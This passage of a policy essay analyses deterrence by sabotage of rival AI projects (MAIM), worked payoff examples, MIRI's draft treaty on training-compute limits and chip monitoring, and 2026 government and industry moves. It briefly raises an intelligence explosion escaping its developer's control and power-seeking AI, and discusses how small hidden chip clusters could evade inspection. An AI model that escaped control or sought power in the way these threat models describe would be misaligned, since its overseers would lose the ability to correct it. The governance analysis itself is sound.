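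In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state which halts its AI programme loses the programme, and that a successful attack leaves it in essentially the same position. If S equals H, the right-hand side of the second formula is 1, so no chance of sabotage below 100% is high enough to deter the state. Suppose that V is 10 and that both S and H are 4. Even with a 90% chance of sabotage, racing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is better than the 4 from stopping.

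The threat works if sabotage leaves the state worse off than stopping would. Suppose S is only 1, because the state has wasted its money and fallen behind a rival that nobody attacked. With an 80% chance of sabotage, racing is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, which is less than the 4 it gets from stopping, so the state stops. The table shows how much the result depends on S when V is 10 and H is 4.

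| What sabotage does | Value left (S) | Chance of sabotage needed to stop the state |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the project briefly | 8 | Not even certainty is enough |
| Ends the project | 4 | At certainty the state is indifferent |
| Ends the project and leaves the state behind its rival | 1 | Above 67% |
| Ends the project and brings further punishment | −5 | Above 40% |

A state that stops early can usually use its money, chips and staff for other AI work, which is a reason to expect it to lose less by stopping than by having its project sabotaged. But a president who abandons a famous project under foreign pressure looks weak, while one whose project is sabotaged can blame an enemy. Such a leader could therefore see stopping as the greater loss, in which case even a fully credible threat of sabotage would fail.

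The value of stopping also depends on what the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this by revising the prisoner's dilemma that racers believe they are in. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Others might steal the winner's models or attack its project, and an intelligence explosion fast enough to produce such a lead might escape the winner's control.

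After these changes, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. Only the order of the numbers has much meaning, but if we treat them as real quantities, even a small threat could deter the state from racing. With a 10% chance of sabotage that leaves it with nothing, racing is worth 2.7 and holding back is worth 3. But if its rival is racing, the state gets 0 by holding back and 0.9 by racing. It now gets 0 whether it holds back or is sabotaged, which is the case that Rehman and his colleagues describe. A government that races while threatening its rival therefore removes most of the rival's reason to hold back.

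The rival also has to believe that stopping will protect it. Iran had not built a bomb when it was attacked in 2025. If a state that stops still has a 30% chance of being sabotaged, because spies may misread what remains of its AI work, the value of stopping falls from 4 to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. The chance of sabotage it must face if it keeps racing, for the threat to deter it, then rises from 67% to 77%.

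### Whether the rival would believe the threat

The threatened state has to judge m for itself, and it may well judge it low. Effective sabotage requires another government to notice the project in time, consider it dangerous enough, decide to act and succeed. In IAPS's essay on deterring superintelligence, Oscar Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. Suppose, for illustration, that China would then have a 60% chance of seeing the danger in time, an 80% chance of deciding to act and a 70% chance of success. The chance of effective sabotage would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 24%, far below the 67% in the example.

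Other states could raise the chance that someone stops the project. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it started an intelligence recursion, since they too would suffer from a loss of control. If three governments each had a 24% chance of stopping the project and acted independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 55%. But in practice they would probably share some of the same intelligence and doubts.

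Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find the decision to act the hardest step to believe. A state considering sabotage can itself be threatened with retaliation. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders took that seriously, they might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, so the attacker would look like the aggressor.

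Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat in defence of vague red lines. But if that threat is as effective as they think, it should also make Beijing hesitate before disabling an American data centre, which means deterrence can protect an AI project from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could build a strategy on this by hardening its projects, hiding their progress and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on red lines and escalation.

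Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer concerns the milder steps a state could take against a rival. Intelligence agencies spy and military cyber units prepare attacks even when the stakes are low, because that is their job. Espionage against a rival's AI projects is therefore almost certain, and preparations to attack its data centres are very likely. But carrying out the attacks is a political decision, which the agencies' mandates do not settle. A state can probably convince a rival that it will interfere in small ways, but such interference is the least likely to stop a determined rival. The rival has most reason to think the state is bluffing when it threatens attacks that could.

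Rendall and colleagues likewise find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. The threat should become more credible as the project nears completion, but by then the project may also be hardest to attack.

### Attribution and lasting damage

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a state that is attacked knows whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would know this after an attack with advanced AI, which could imitate another country's code and communication habits. They list attribution as one of seven features that made mutual assured destruction stable but are missing or doubtful in MAIM.

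Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A saboteur acts because a project threatens it, without waiting for an attack, and the sabotage sets the project back whether or not anyone learns who did it. This is a good reply for deterrence by denial, because a project that is bound to fail is a poor investment even if its owner doesn't know which country would sabotage it. Anonymity may also make the threat more believable, because the saboteur has less reason to fear retaliation.

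Anonymity, however, weakens the escalation ladder, because the developer may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, repair it and carry on, unaware that worse could follow. The saboteur therefore has to choose between an attack it can deny and one the developer will recognize as a warning. The victim might also blame the wrong country. If Russia secretly damaged an American project during a dispute between Washington and Beijing, the United States might retaliate against China.

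The effects of sabotage could also be short-lived. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that research on algorithms does not depend on any one building. Suppose the first attack delays a project by six months, and each later attack delays it by half as much as the one before because the developer learns to protect itself. The total delay would stay under a year, however many attacks there were.

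MAIM is only meant to buy some years. A series of short delays would not achieve that, but a long interruption in the supply of chips might. Any delay is also worth far more if researchers find a reliable way to control AI during it than if the developer only improves its defences.

In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a rival's model is also a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is much easier than lasting sabotage and could reduce the fear of domination. But it would not slow the leader, and it would give a second government a possibly dangerous model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, hostile rivals are most likely to abandon precautions when they are equally capable.

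### Steering a rival towards a safer method

A state can stay in the race without using its fastest method, so a threat aimed mainly at an intelligence recursion could steer even a determined rival towards slower research, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope.

This answers the objection of Rehman and his colleagues better than a more frightening threat would, because it works even if sabotage is no worse than stopping. Suppose again that S and H are both 4. If nobody interferes, a recursion is worth 10 and slower research led by people is worth 6. Under one threat, a recursion has an 80% chance of being sabotaged and the slower research has a 10% chance. Under a wider threat, both have an 80% chance.

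| What the state does | No threat | Threat mainly against a recursion | Same threat against all pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a recursion | 10 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Continues research led by people | 6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Stops | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a threat of sabotage, the state starts a recursion. If the threat falls mainly on a recursion, the state chooses the slower research. If the threat covers all pursuit of superintelligence equally, the state again does best by starting a recursion, because the slower research no longer lowers its risk of sabotage. Threatening the whole pursuit can therefore fail to stop a rival and also push it back to the most dangerous way of continuing.

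The result changes if sabotage would leave the state worse off than stopping. With an S of 1, the wider threat would reduce the value of a recursion to 2.8 and the value of the slower research to 2, so the state would stop. A government considering a threat against all pursuit therefore has to be confident that it can do its rival serious and lasting harm. Otherwise, it will probably do better to leave the rival a tolerable way to continue.

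Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat slows a state even if nobody carries it out, because a state that insists on racing has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. Suppose that protection reduces V from 10 to 9 but also cuts the chance of sabotage from 80% to 40%. If S is 1, racing is now worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8, up from 2.8 without the protection. A state that would otherwise have stopped now races, though more slowly than it would have without the threat.

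Protection may also become easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that frontier projects could use large numbers of AI systems to fix flaws in the projects' software, and so become resistant even to high-priority attacks by other states. The leader would have the best AI for this work. AI would also help attackers, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

### How a threat could speed the race up

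Protecting a project from sabotage slows it down, but other responses to the threat could make it faster or more dangerous. A developer that fears an attack on one large site may spread its work over many smaller ones. Each attack would then do less damage, and a limit on the size of data centres would be harder to enforce. Training across many sites is less efficient with present methods, so spreading out would slow the developer at first. But the fear of attack would give it a reason to improve those methods, and whatever it learned would remain useful if the threat went away.

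A government threatened with sabotage may hide its AI work. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy even without such a threat, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. The threat adds a military reason for secrecy to the commercial ones, and a government might respond by taking over the project and barring outside evaluators. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a large secret programme to enrich uranium, whose full extent inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War ten years later. Historians disagree about how far Iraq would have gone without the attack, so the case suggests that sabotage could speed up a weapons programme but doesn't prove it.

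Of the ways a state could respond to the threat of sabotage, rushing to finish is the most likely to make a loss of control worse. Suppose that a careful project takes 24 months and has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, while a hasty one takes 12 months and has a 20% chance. With no threat of sabotage, the careful project succeeds 90% of the time and the hasty one 80%, so a patient state chooses the careful project. Now suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that sabotage ends the project. The careful project survives all 24 months 29% of the time and succeeds 26% of the time, while the hasty one survives its 12 months 54% of the time and succeeds 43% of the time. The state now chooses the hasty project, even though this doubles the chance of disaster if the project survives to the end.

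The effect of the threat depends on whether saboteurs treat careful and hasty projects differently. If they tried much harder to stop a hasty project, so that its monthly risk of being stopped was 10% and the careful project's was 1%, the careful project would succeed 71% of the time and the hasty one only 23%. The state would then be careful. But this would work only if its opponents could tell the two apart and the state trusted them to do so. Spies who saw only a large data centre could not tell which kind of project it was, and secrecy would make it harder.

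A dash to finish is also most tempting near the end. A project with two months left at that 5% monthly risk has a 90% chance of surviving both, so its owner may think it is too late to give up. Gradual escalation could add to this temptation, because the owner would learn from each warning that a more serious attack is coming.

### The comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues want limits on hardening data centres, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. It rested on the view that a defence good enough to worry the other side would only lead that side to build more missiles. AI could follow the same pattern if one state hardens its data centres against cyberattacks, since its rival may prepare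 to use missiles instead.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was far easier to verify than a ban on hardening AI projects against sabotage would be. Interceptors need launchers and large radars, which satellites could photograph, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Software security is mostly invisible from outside. A ban on hardening would also take away security that every responsible developer needs, whereas the superpowers could give up missile shields for their cities and still secure their warheads.

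The Cold War superpowers also protected their missiles by putting them in submarines and concrete silos, so that neither side could hope to disarm the other by striking first. The arrangement was stable because the weapons were protected while the cities were exposed. MAIM would expose the AI projects, which in this comparison are more like the weapons than the cities. Cold War strategists feared exposed weapons because they tempt both sides to attack early.

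MAIM partly avoids this problem. An attack on a data centre leaves the victim's nuclear missiles intact, and usually its spies and hackers too, so the victim can still retaliate, which reduces the gain from striking first. That would change if a country came to rely on its most advanced AI for cyber operations, because destroying the AI would then also destroy its ability to retaliate that way. The temptation to strike first could therefore grow as the technology improves.

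In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, so that it can deter a conflict over AI without disrupting its own technological progress. Mazarr also favours resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience gives a rival less reason to attack, because an attack would achieve less. But it does not by itself slow a hasty project, and it could help one survive, so it addresses the danger of war better than the danger of losing control of AI.

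The treaty also shows that shared vulnerability can last a long time without being permanent. It survived thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against other countries' missiles. The two sides were roughly equal when they signed it, whereas a country that believes it is winning the AI race has less reason to leave its lead exposed. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American government that did might face accusations of giving in to blackmail.

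### What mutual deterrence could achieve

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence may still be worth trying. They oppose racing but do not count MAIM as a form of it, because mutual deterrence slows both sides, while a racing state tries to slow its rival and speed itself up. They expect the slowdown to be temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving and developers would eventually be able to pass today's frontier without huge data centres.

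Even a temporary slowdown could help people keep control of AI, because researchers would have longer to study each generation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if the pressure to compete keeps the developer from stopping when it is. A state that fears sabotage more than falling behind could stop. A slowdown would also allow more time for laws and international agreements, which better technology does little to speed up.

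These benefits depend on moderate threats, which would disappear if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the danger of relying on missiles alone with the example of a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI so far in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the government considers firing missiles at the site, and so risks nuclear war.

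The threat of sabotage could become unstable if even one important state lacked the means for effective cyberattacks, or could not do enough damage with them to stop the project that worried it most. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models. MAIM might therefore hold between the United States and China but still fail because of a third country.

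Deterrence could also affect what kind of AI states build. Each state would want AI that could outwit and police its rival, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that this would encourage AI that seeks power. But states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and deterrence might give researchers more time to make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk from misaligned AI, or whether it is more likely than an unrestrained race to lead to nuclear escalation. They think deterrence deserves most attention if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent, and there are few other ways to limit the danger.

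### Dangers of the race and dangers of the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race, rather than MAIM, for the poor visibility that Arnold described in AI Frontiers. They also blame it for many other problems that critics attribute to MAIM, including the risk, raised by Rehman and his colleagues, that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. They argue that without MAIM, frightened states would still attack, but with no agreed escalation ladder or warnings.

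The claim is partly right, but for each of the main dangers the threat also adds something of its own.

| Danger | What exists without the threat | What the threat adds | If it covers all pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attack | Governments misread each other's projects | Prepared attacks and a promise to use them | More harmless projects become targets |
| Loss of control | Competitors skip precautions | A reason to use a slower method, or to finish sooner | The slower method is no longer safer from attack |
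| Secrecy | Developers hide their methods from competitors | A reason to hide sites and staff from attackers | Even early research may go into hiding |
| War | A state may attack because it fears a rival's lead | A reputation to defend once it has made a threat | More occasions on which it has to act or back down |

Critics of MAIM could press hardest on the way a public threat puts a government's reputation at stake. A government that has publicly promised sabotage weakens all its other threats if it lets a rival start an intelligence recursion, so it may attack even when it considers the danger tolerable and would otherwise have done nothing.

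The threat's overall effect depends on what states would do without it. If they would sabotage any serious bid for superintelligence anyway, announcing this in advance mostly helps, because the racer can take it into account before spending its money. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a world of mutual sabotage threats may be the default and would probably be safer than an international arms race, although states could still build misaligned AI. But if most governments would otherwise dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect, a campaign to convince them that they must threaten one another would create much of the danger it was meant to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Delaney's figure of 70% suggests that the truth is somewhere in between, and that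 the threat would partly organise fears states already have and partly spread those fears.

A threat to sabotage any pursuit of superintelligence also requires a state to give up more, so the chance of sabotage has to be higher to deter it. Suppose V is 10 and S is 1. If the state only has to avoid a recursion, it can continue slower research worth 6, and a 44% chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. If it has to give up the pursuit and is left with 4, the chance has to exceed 67%. If it also has to abandon ordinary AI business and is left with 2, the chance has to exceed 89%. Yet sabotage is least credible at these early stages. A government that wants its rival to stop this early would need to make stopping more attractive, and could begin by offering to stop as well.

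## Restraining the race by agreement

A government that offers to stop racing if its rival does too takes the first step towards an agreement. Each side would accept the limits it wants for the other, declare its AI projects, let the other check them, and use force only against violations. Such an agreement would make it worse for a state to keep racing, as a threat does, but would also make it safer to stop, because the state would know its rival had stopped too.

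In the earlier example, racing was worth 10 to a state, stopping 4 and being sabotaged 1, so it stopped only if the chance of sabotage was above 67%. Suppose an agreement raises the value of stopping to 7, because the state no longer has to fear falling behind. The state then stops if the chance that others will catch and stop it is above 33%. But secret racing may also become more tempting, since a state that cheated would have no competitors. If this raises the value of racing from 10 to 13, the chance has to be above (13 − 7) / (13 − 1), or 50%, which is still easier to achieve than 67%.

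A state under threat also has to guess how much restraint will satisfy its opponents, and Iran's experience suggests that a state can guess wrong. Under an agreement, the state would know in advance what it was allowed to do, and inspectors could confirm that it was doing nothing else.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four MIRI researchers published in 2025 and presented at a conference in 2026. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using the AI they already have. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The researchers want almost every country to join. They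 estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Under the draft, the parties would treat any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what a project is for. This avoids the main difficulty with a red line at "bids for dominance", which requires a rival to judge intentions.

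The central limit applies to the number of calculations that go into training a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² calculations | Anyone may do it without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Forbidden |

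The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations is strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They point out that states have previously accepted limits below their existing strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

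To enforce the training limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Each state would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic half of their maximum speed, they would take about a week to do 10²² calculations and two years to do 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore train small models but could not practically reach the forbidden level.

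At the same speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ calculations in under three hours. Inspectors would have to monitor such a site continuously, and a state that expelled them could break the limit the same day. MIRI's researchers considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against it because people would also lose the use of safe AI.

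A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000, but MIRI's researchers think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A hidden group of 100 H100s could reach the forbidden level of training compute in about four months. The resulting model would be no more dangerous than those the public already had in 2025, but later models trained with the same amount of compute would be more dangerous if researchers kept finding ways to use it more efficiently.

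New chips should be easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Taiwan's political status need not prevent inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, and MIRI's researchers suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

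### Why the draft restricts research

Better methods would steadily weaken any computing limits, including the draft's. MIRI's researchers use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. To offer the same protection after three years, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to about 0.6 of a chip, so inspectors would have to monitor single chips and eventually home computers. If AI doubled the pace of such improvements, the limit would have to fall below two chips within a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The same source estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

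For this reason the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions extend to better AI chips and to methods of training across many small sites, which would make cheating easier to hide. Research for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. An American law of 1946 makes much information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside the government, though no court has settled whether this is constitutional.

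Part of this reasoning is already out of date. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers did not find it obvious that anyone could make much progress towards superintelligence just by running existing models, so they designed most of their checks to detect training. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. A state could use such models for forbidden research while claiming that they were serving customers. MIRI's researchers admit that monitoring what a finished model is doing is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. They gave this as a reason to act before dangerous models existed, and the delay since then has made their plan harder to enforce.

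### How the parties would enforce the draft

A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. These steps could take little more than a week, while the earlier example allowed ten weeks to detect a violation, decide on a response and act. But the steps begin only when somebody suspects a violation.

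The Council is the weak point, because an inspection of this kind needs the consent of every member. The United States or China could therefore block one on its own territory, and either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would keep its own intelligence services and have inspectors at declared sites. But if one of them cheated, enforcement would depend on what the other was prepared to do.

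The draft permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from seizing chips to military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states would first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacking state would have to announce its purpose and the conditions for ending the attack, and the Council would review the action. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. That promise might hold if the target were a small country, but it is hard to believe that China or the United States would keep it after the other attacked one of its data centres.

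*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that governments are not yet willing to accept any of this. It therefore proposes starting with openness and confidence-building and adding stricter measures as support grows. States could also register their chips in stages, starting with sites of more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and adding those with more than 10,000 over the next 30. A gradual start is more realistic, but it gives states more time to hide chips and lets research continue in the meantime.

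The draft agreement has no fixed end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. MIRI's researchers accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough.

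### Milder designs

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes restricting attacks on AI development rather than development itself. The United States and China would formally promise not to strike each other's AI projects. They would also avoid using new AI abilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate the other, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Meanwhile, the United States would watch China's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society more resilient.

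Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single advance would give one country dominance, and there would be little reason for a preventive war. His plan suits that future well, but it would work badly if AI rapidly improved itself, because nobody would have to slow down while researchers were still learning to control the systems. Some of his measures would also make a later halt harder. He suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that no single attack could destroy it, whereas MIRI's researchers want states to declare and concentrate it, partly so that others could disable it.

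In *Idea*, a note published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) proposes a pause when an intelligence explosion seems to be starting. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would decide when that point had come. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month and hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and on the problems that very fast progress would bring, such as new weapons and the ownership of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models. According to MacAskill, the United States would probably still have the final say.

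A month's pause would do little to weaken the United States' position if its lead were still around six months. But if research in both countries were already running ten times as fast as today, a rival that ignored the pause could overtake it. A very fast explosion could also be well under way before the delegates met. MacAskill thinks an explosion lasting only days or weeks is very unlikely, and suggests that states could agree beforehand to pause as soon as the experts gave the signal. He gives two replies to the objection that a dominant United States could ignore the treaties afterwards: it might choose to honour them, or the convention could place further development under an international project. The second reply is stronger, because such a project would limit American power while the United States could still be held to its promises. MacAskill does not plan to develop the idea further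 at present.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and as the least bad plan the group knows of. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, but believes they can slow its arrival until the world is ready. A scenario can show that such a delay is conceivable, but it is not evidence that the two governments would act to bring it about.

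| Proposal | What it restrains | When | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and research towards superintelligence | Once states join, possibly for decades | Use of existing AI and research for particular purposes |
| Plan A | The pace of development | Early enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | Slower development |
| MacAskill's convention | Frontier development | For a month, at the start of an intelligence explosion | All development before the pause, and whatever the treaties allow after it |
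| Mazarr's plan | Attacks on AI projects and threatening uses of AI | From now on | Investment in more capable AI |

Of the four plans, only Mazarr's does not restrain the pursuit of superintelligence at all. MacAskill's restrains it very briefly, in the hope that the treaties will do more.

### Whether states would cheat

A state that cheats could be exposed by its own staff as well as by foreign spies. MIRI's researchers want other countries to offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation, and to their families. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 63%. If other states can then stop the project, this is above the 50% needed in the example at the start. With 50 people, the chance is only about 10%.

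An agreement is therefore much better at preventing a large secret project than a small one. This is reassuring as long as superintelligence requires thousands of chips and hundreds of specialists. MIRI's researchers concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue an entirely different approach to AI, and that their agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded.

The reward for cheating also depends on how far everyone else has cut back. If all other work had stopped, a hidden project with 100,000 chips might be the most advanced in the world. If declared projects were still advancing slowly with millions of chips, the same project would gain its owner much less. States may therefore be less tempted to cheat under a slowdown such as Plan A than under a complete halt, though a slowdown also leaves them closer to superintelligence if the agreement collapses.

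### What a halt would cost

MIRI's researchers acknowledge the drawbacks of an agreement. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. The first is the hardest to dismiss, because more capable AI might cure diseases.

Suppose that better AI would save ten million lives a year. A ten-year delay would result in 100 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or about 1.25% of the eight billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. MIRI's researchers cite many experts who put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, so the delay would have to remove only about an eighth of that danger. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject the delay on these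 figures even if it eliminated the danger. The case for a long halt therefore depends heavily on how likely a disaster is, and on whether researchers would use the extra time to prevent it.

Critics also fear that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments would monitor computing and track researchers, and the United States and China would have vetoes that other countries lacked. MIRI's researchers reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it. For anyone who doubts either, the new surveillance powers are the more certain danger. MIRI's researchers suggest keeping those powers narrow, open to scrutiny and under the control of several countries, but that would be difficult in states that already punish dissent.

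### Whether an agreement needs the threat of force

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. MIRI's researchers largely agree. They say that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated, and that they stated it in their own proposed agreement because deterrence is central to whether it would work.

The history of arms control supports this view only in part. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up thousands of nuclear weapons under treaties that did not authorise either side to attack a violator. A state that suspected cheating could withdraw and start building again, as the United States did in 2019 when it accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Withdrawal is adequate when a cheat gains its advantage slowly, but it would be a poor remedy against a secret recursion that could make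 its owner dominant within months.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Most treaties can succeed despite a few exceptions, but a single exception might defeat a ban on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can lead to enforceable agreements, so they would begin with the threat of sabotage. MIRI's researchers would begin with milder cooperation and write the threat into the final agreement. The Cuban missile crisis is a precedent for what Hendrycks and Khoja hope for. Within a year of it, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Two governments that would never accept limits out of caution alone might accept them to escape a frightening standoff. But the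 United States and the Soviet Union had to survive the crisis first, and a rival that responds to a threat by hiding and hardening its AI projects makes later inspections more difficult.

An agreement would make the threat of force more credible, because everyone would know which acts violated it. Under the rough rule for preventive attacks, a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival only if it was at least 46% sure of the danger. An undeclared data centre would not justify that much confidence by itself, but it would be far more alarming if the country had promised to declare all its chips. A nuclear-armed violator could still retaliate, so the parties would do better to rely on early detection and sanctions than on force.

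### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" added to the calls for a slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

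Coordinating the pace would restrain the pursuit more directly than Amodei's other proposals, but the promises from Anthropic and OpenAI concerned the evaluators. Evaluators may discover that research has become dangerous, but a company can host them without agreeing to stop if they do. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn did restrain its research, although OpenAI chose them itself after its own accidents and could end them without asking anyone.

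On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026). These controls may make accidents less likely, but they don't limit what the companies build or how fast. Trump did not want a limit, and he promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

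A few days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and a separate channel for serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The White House announcement did not specify when the incident channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

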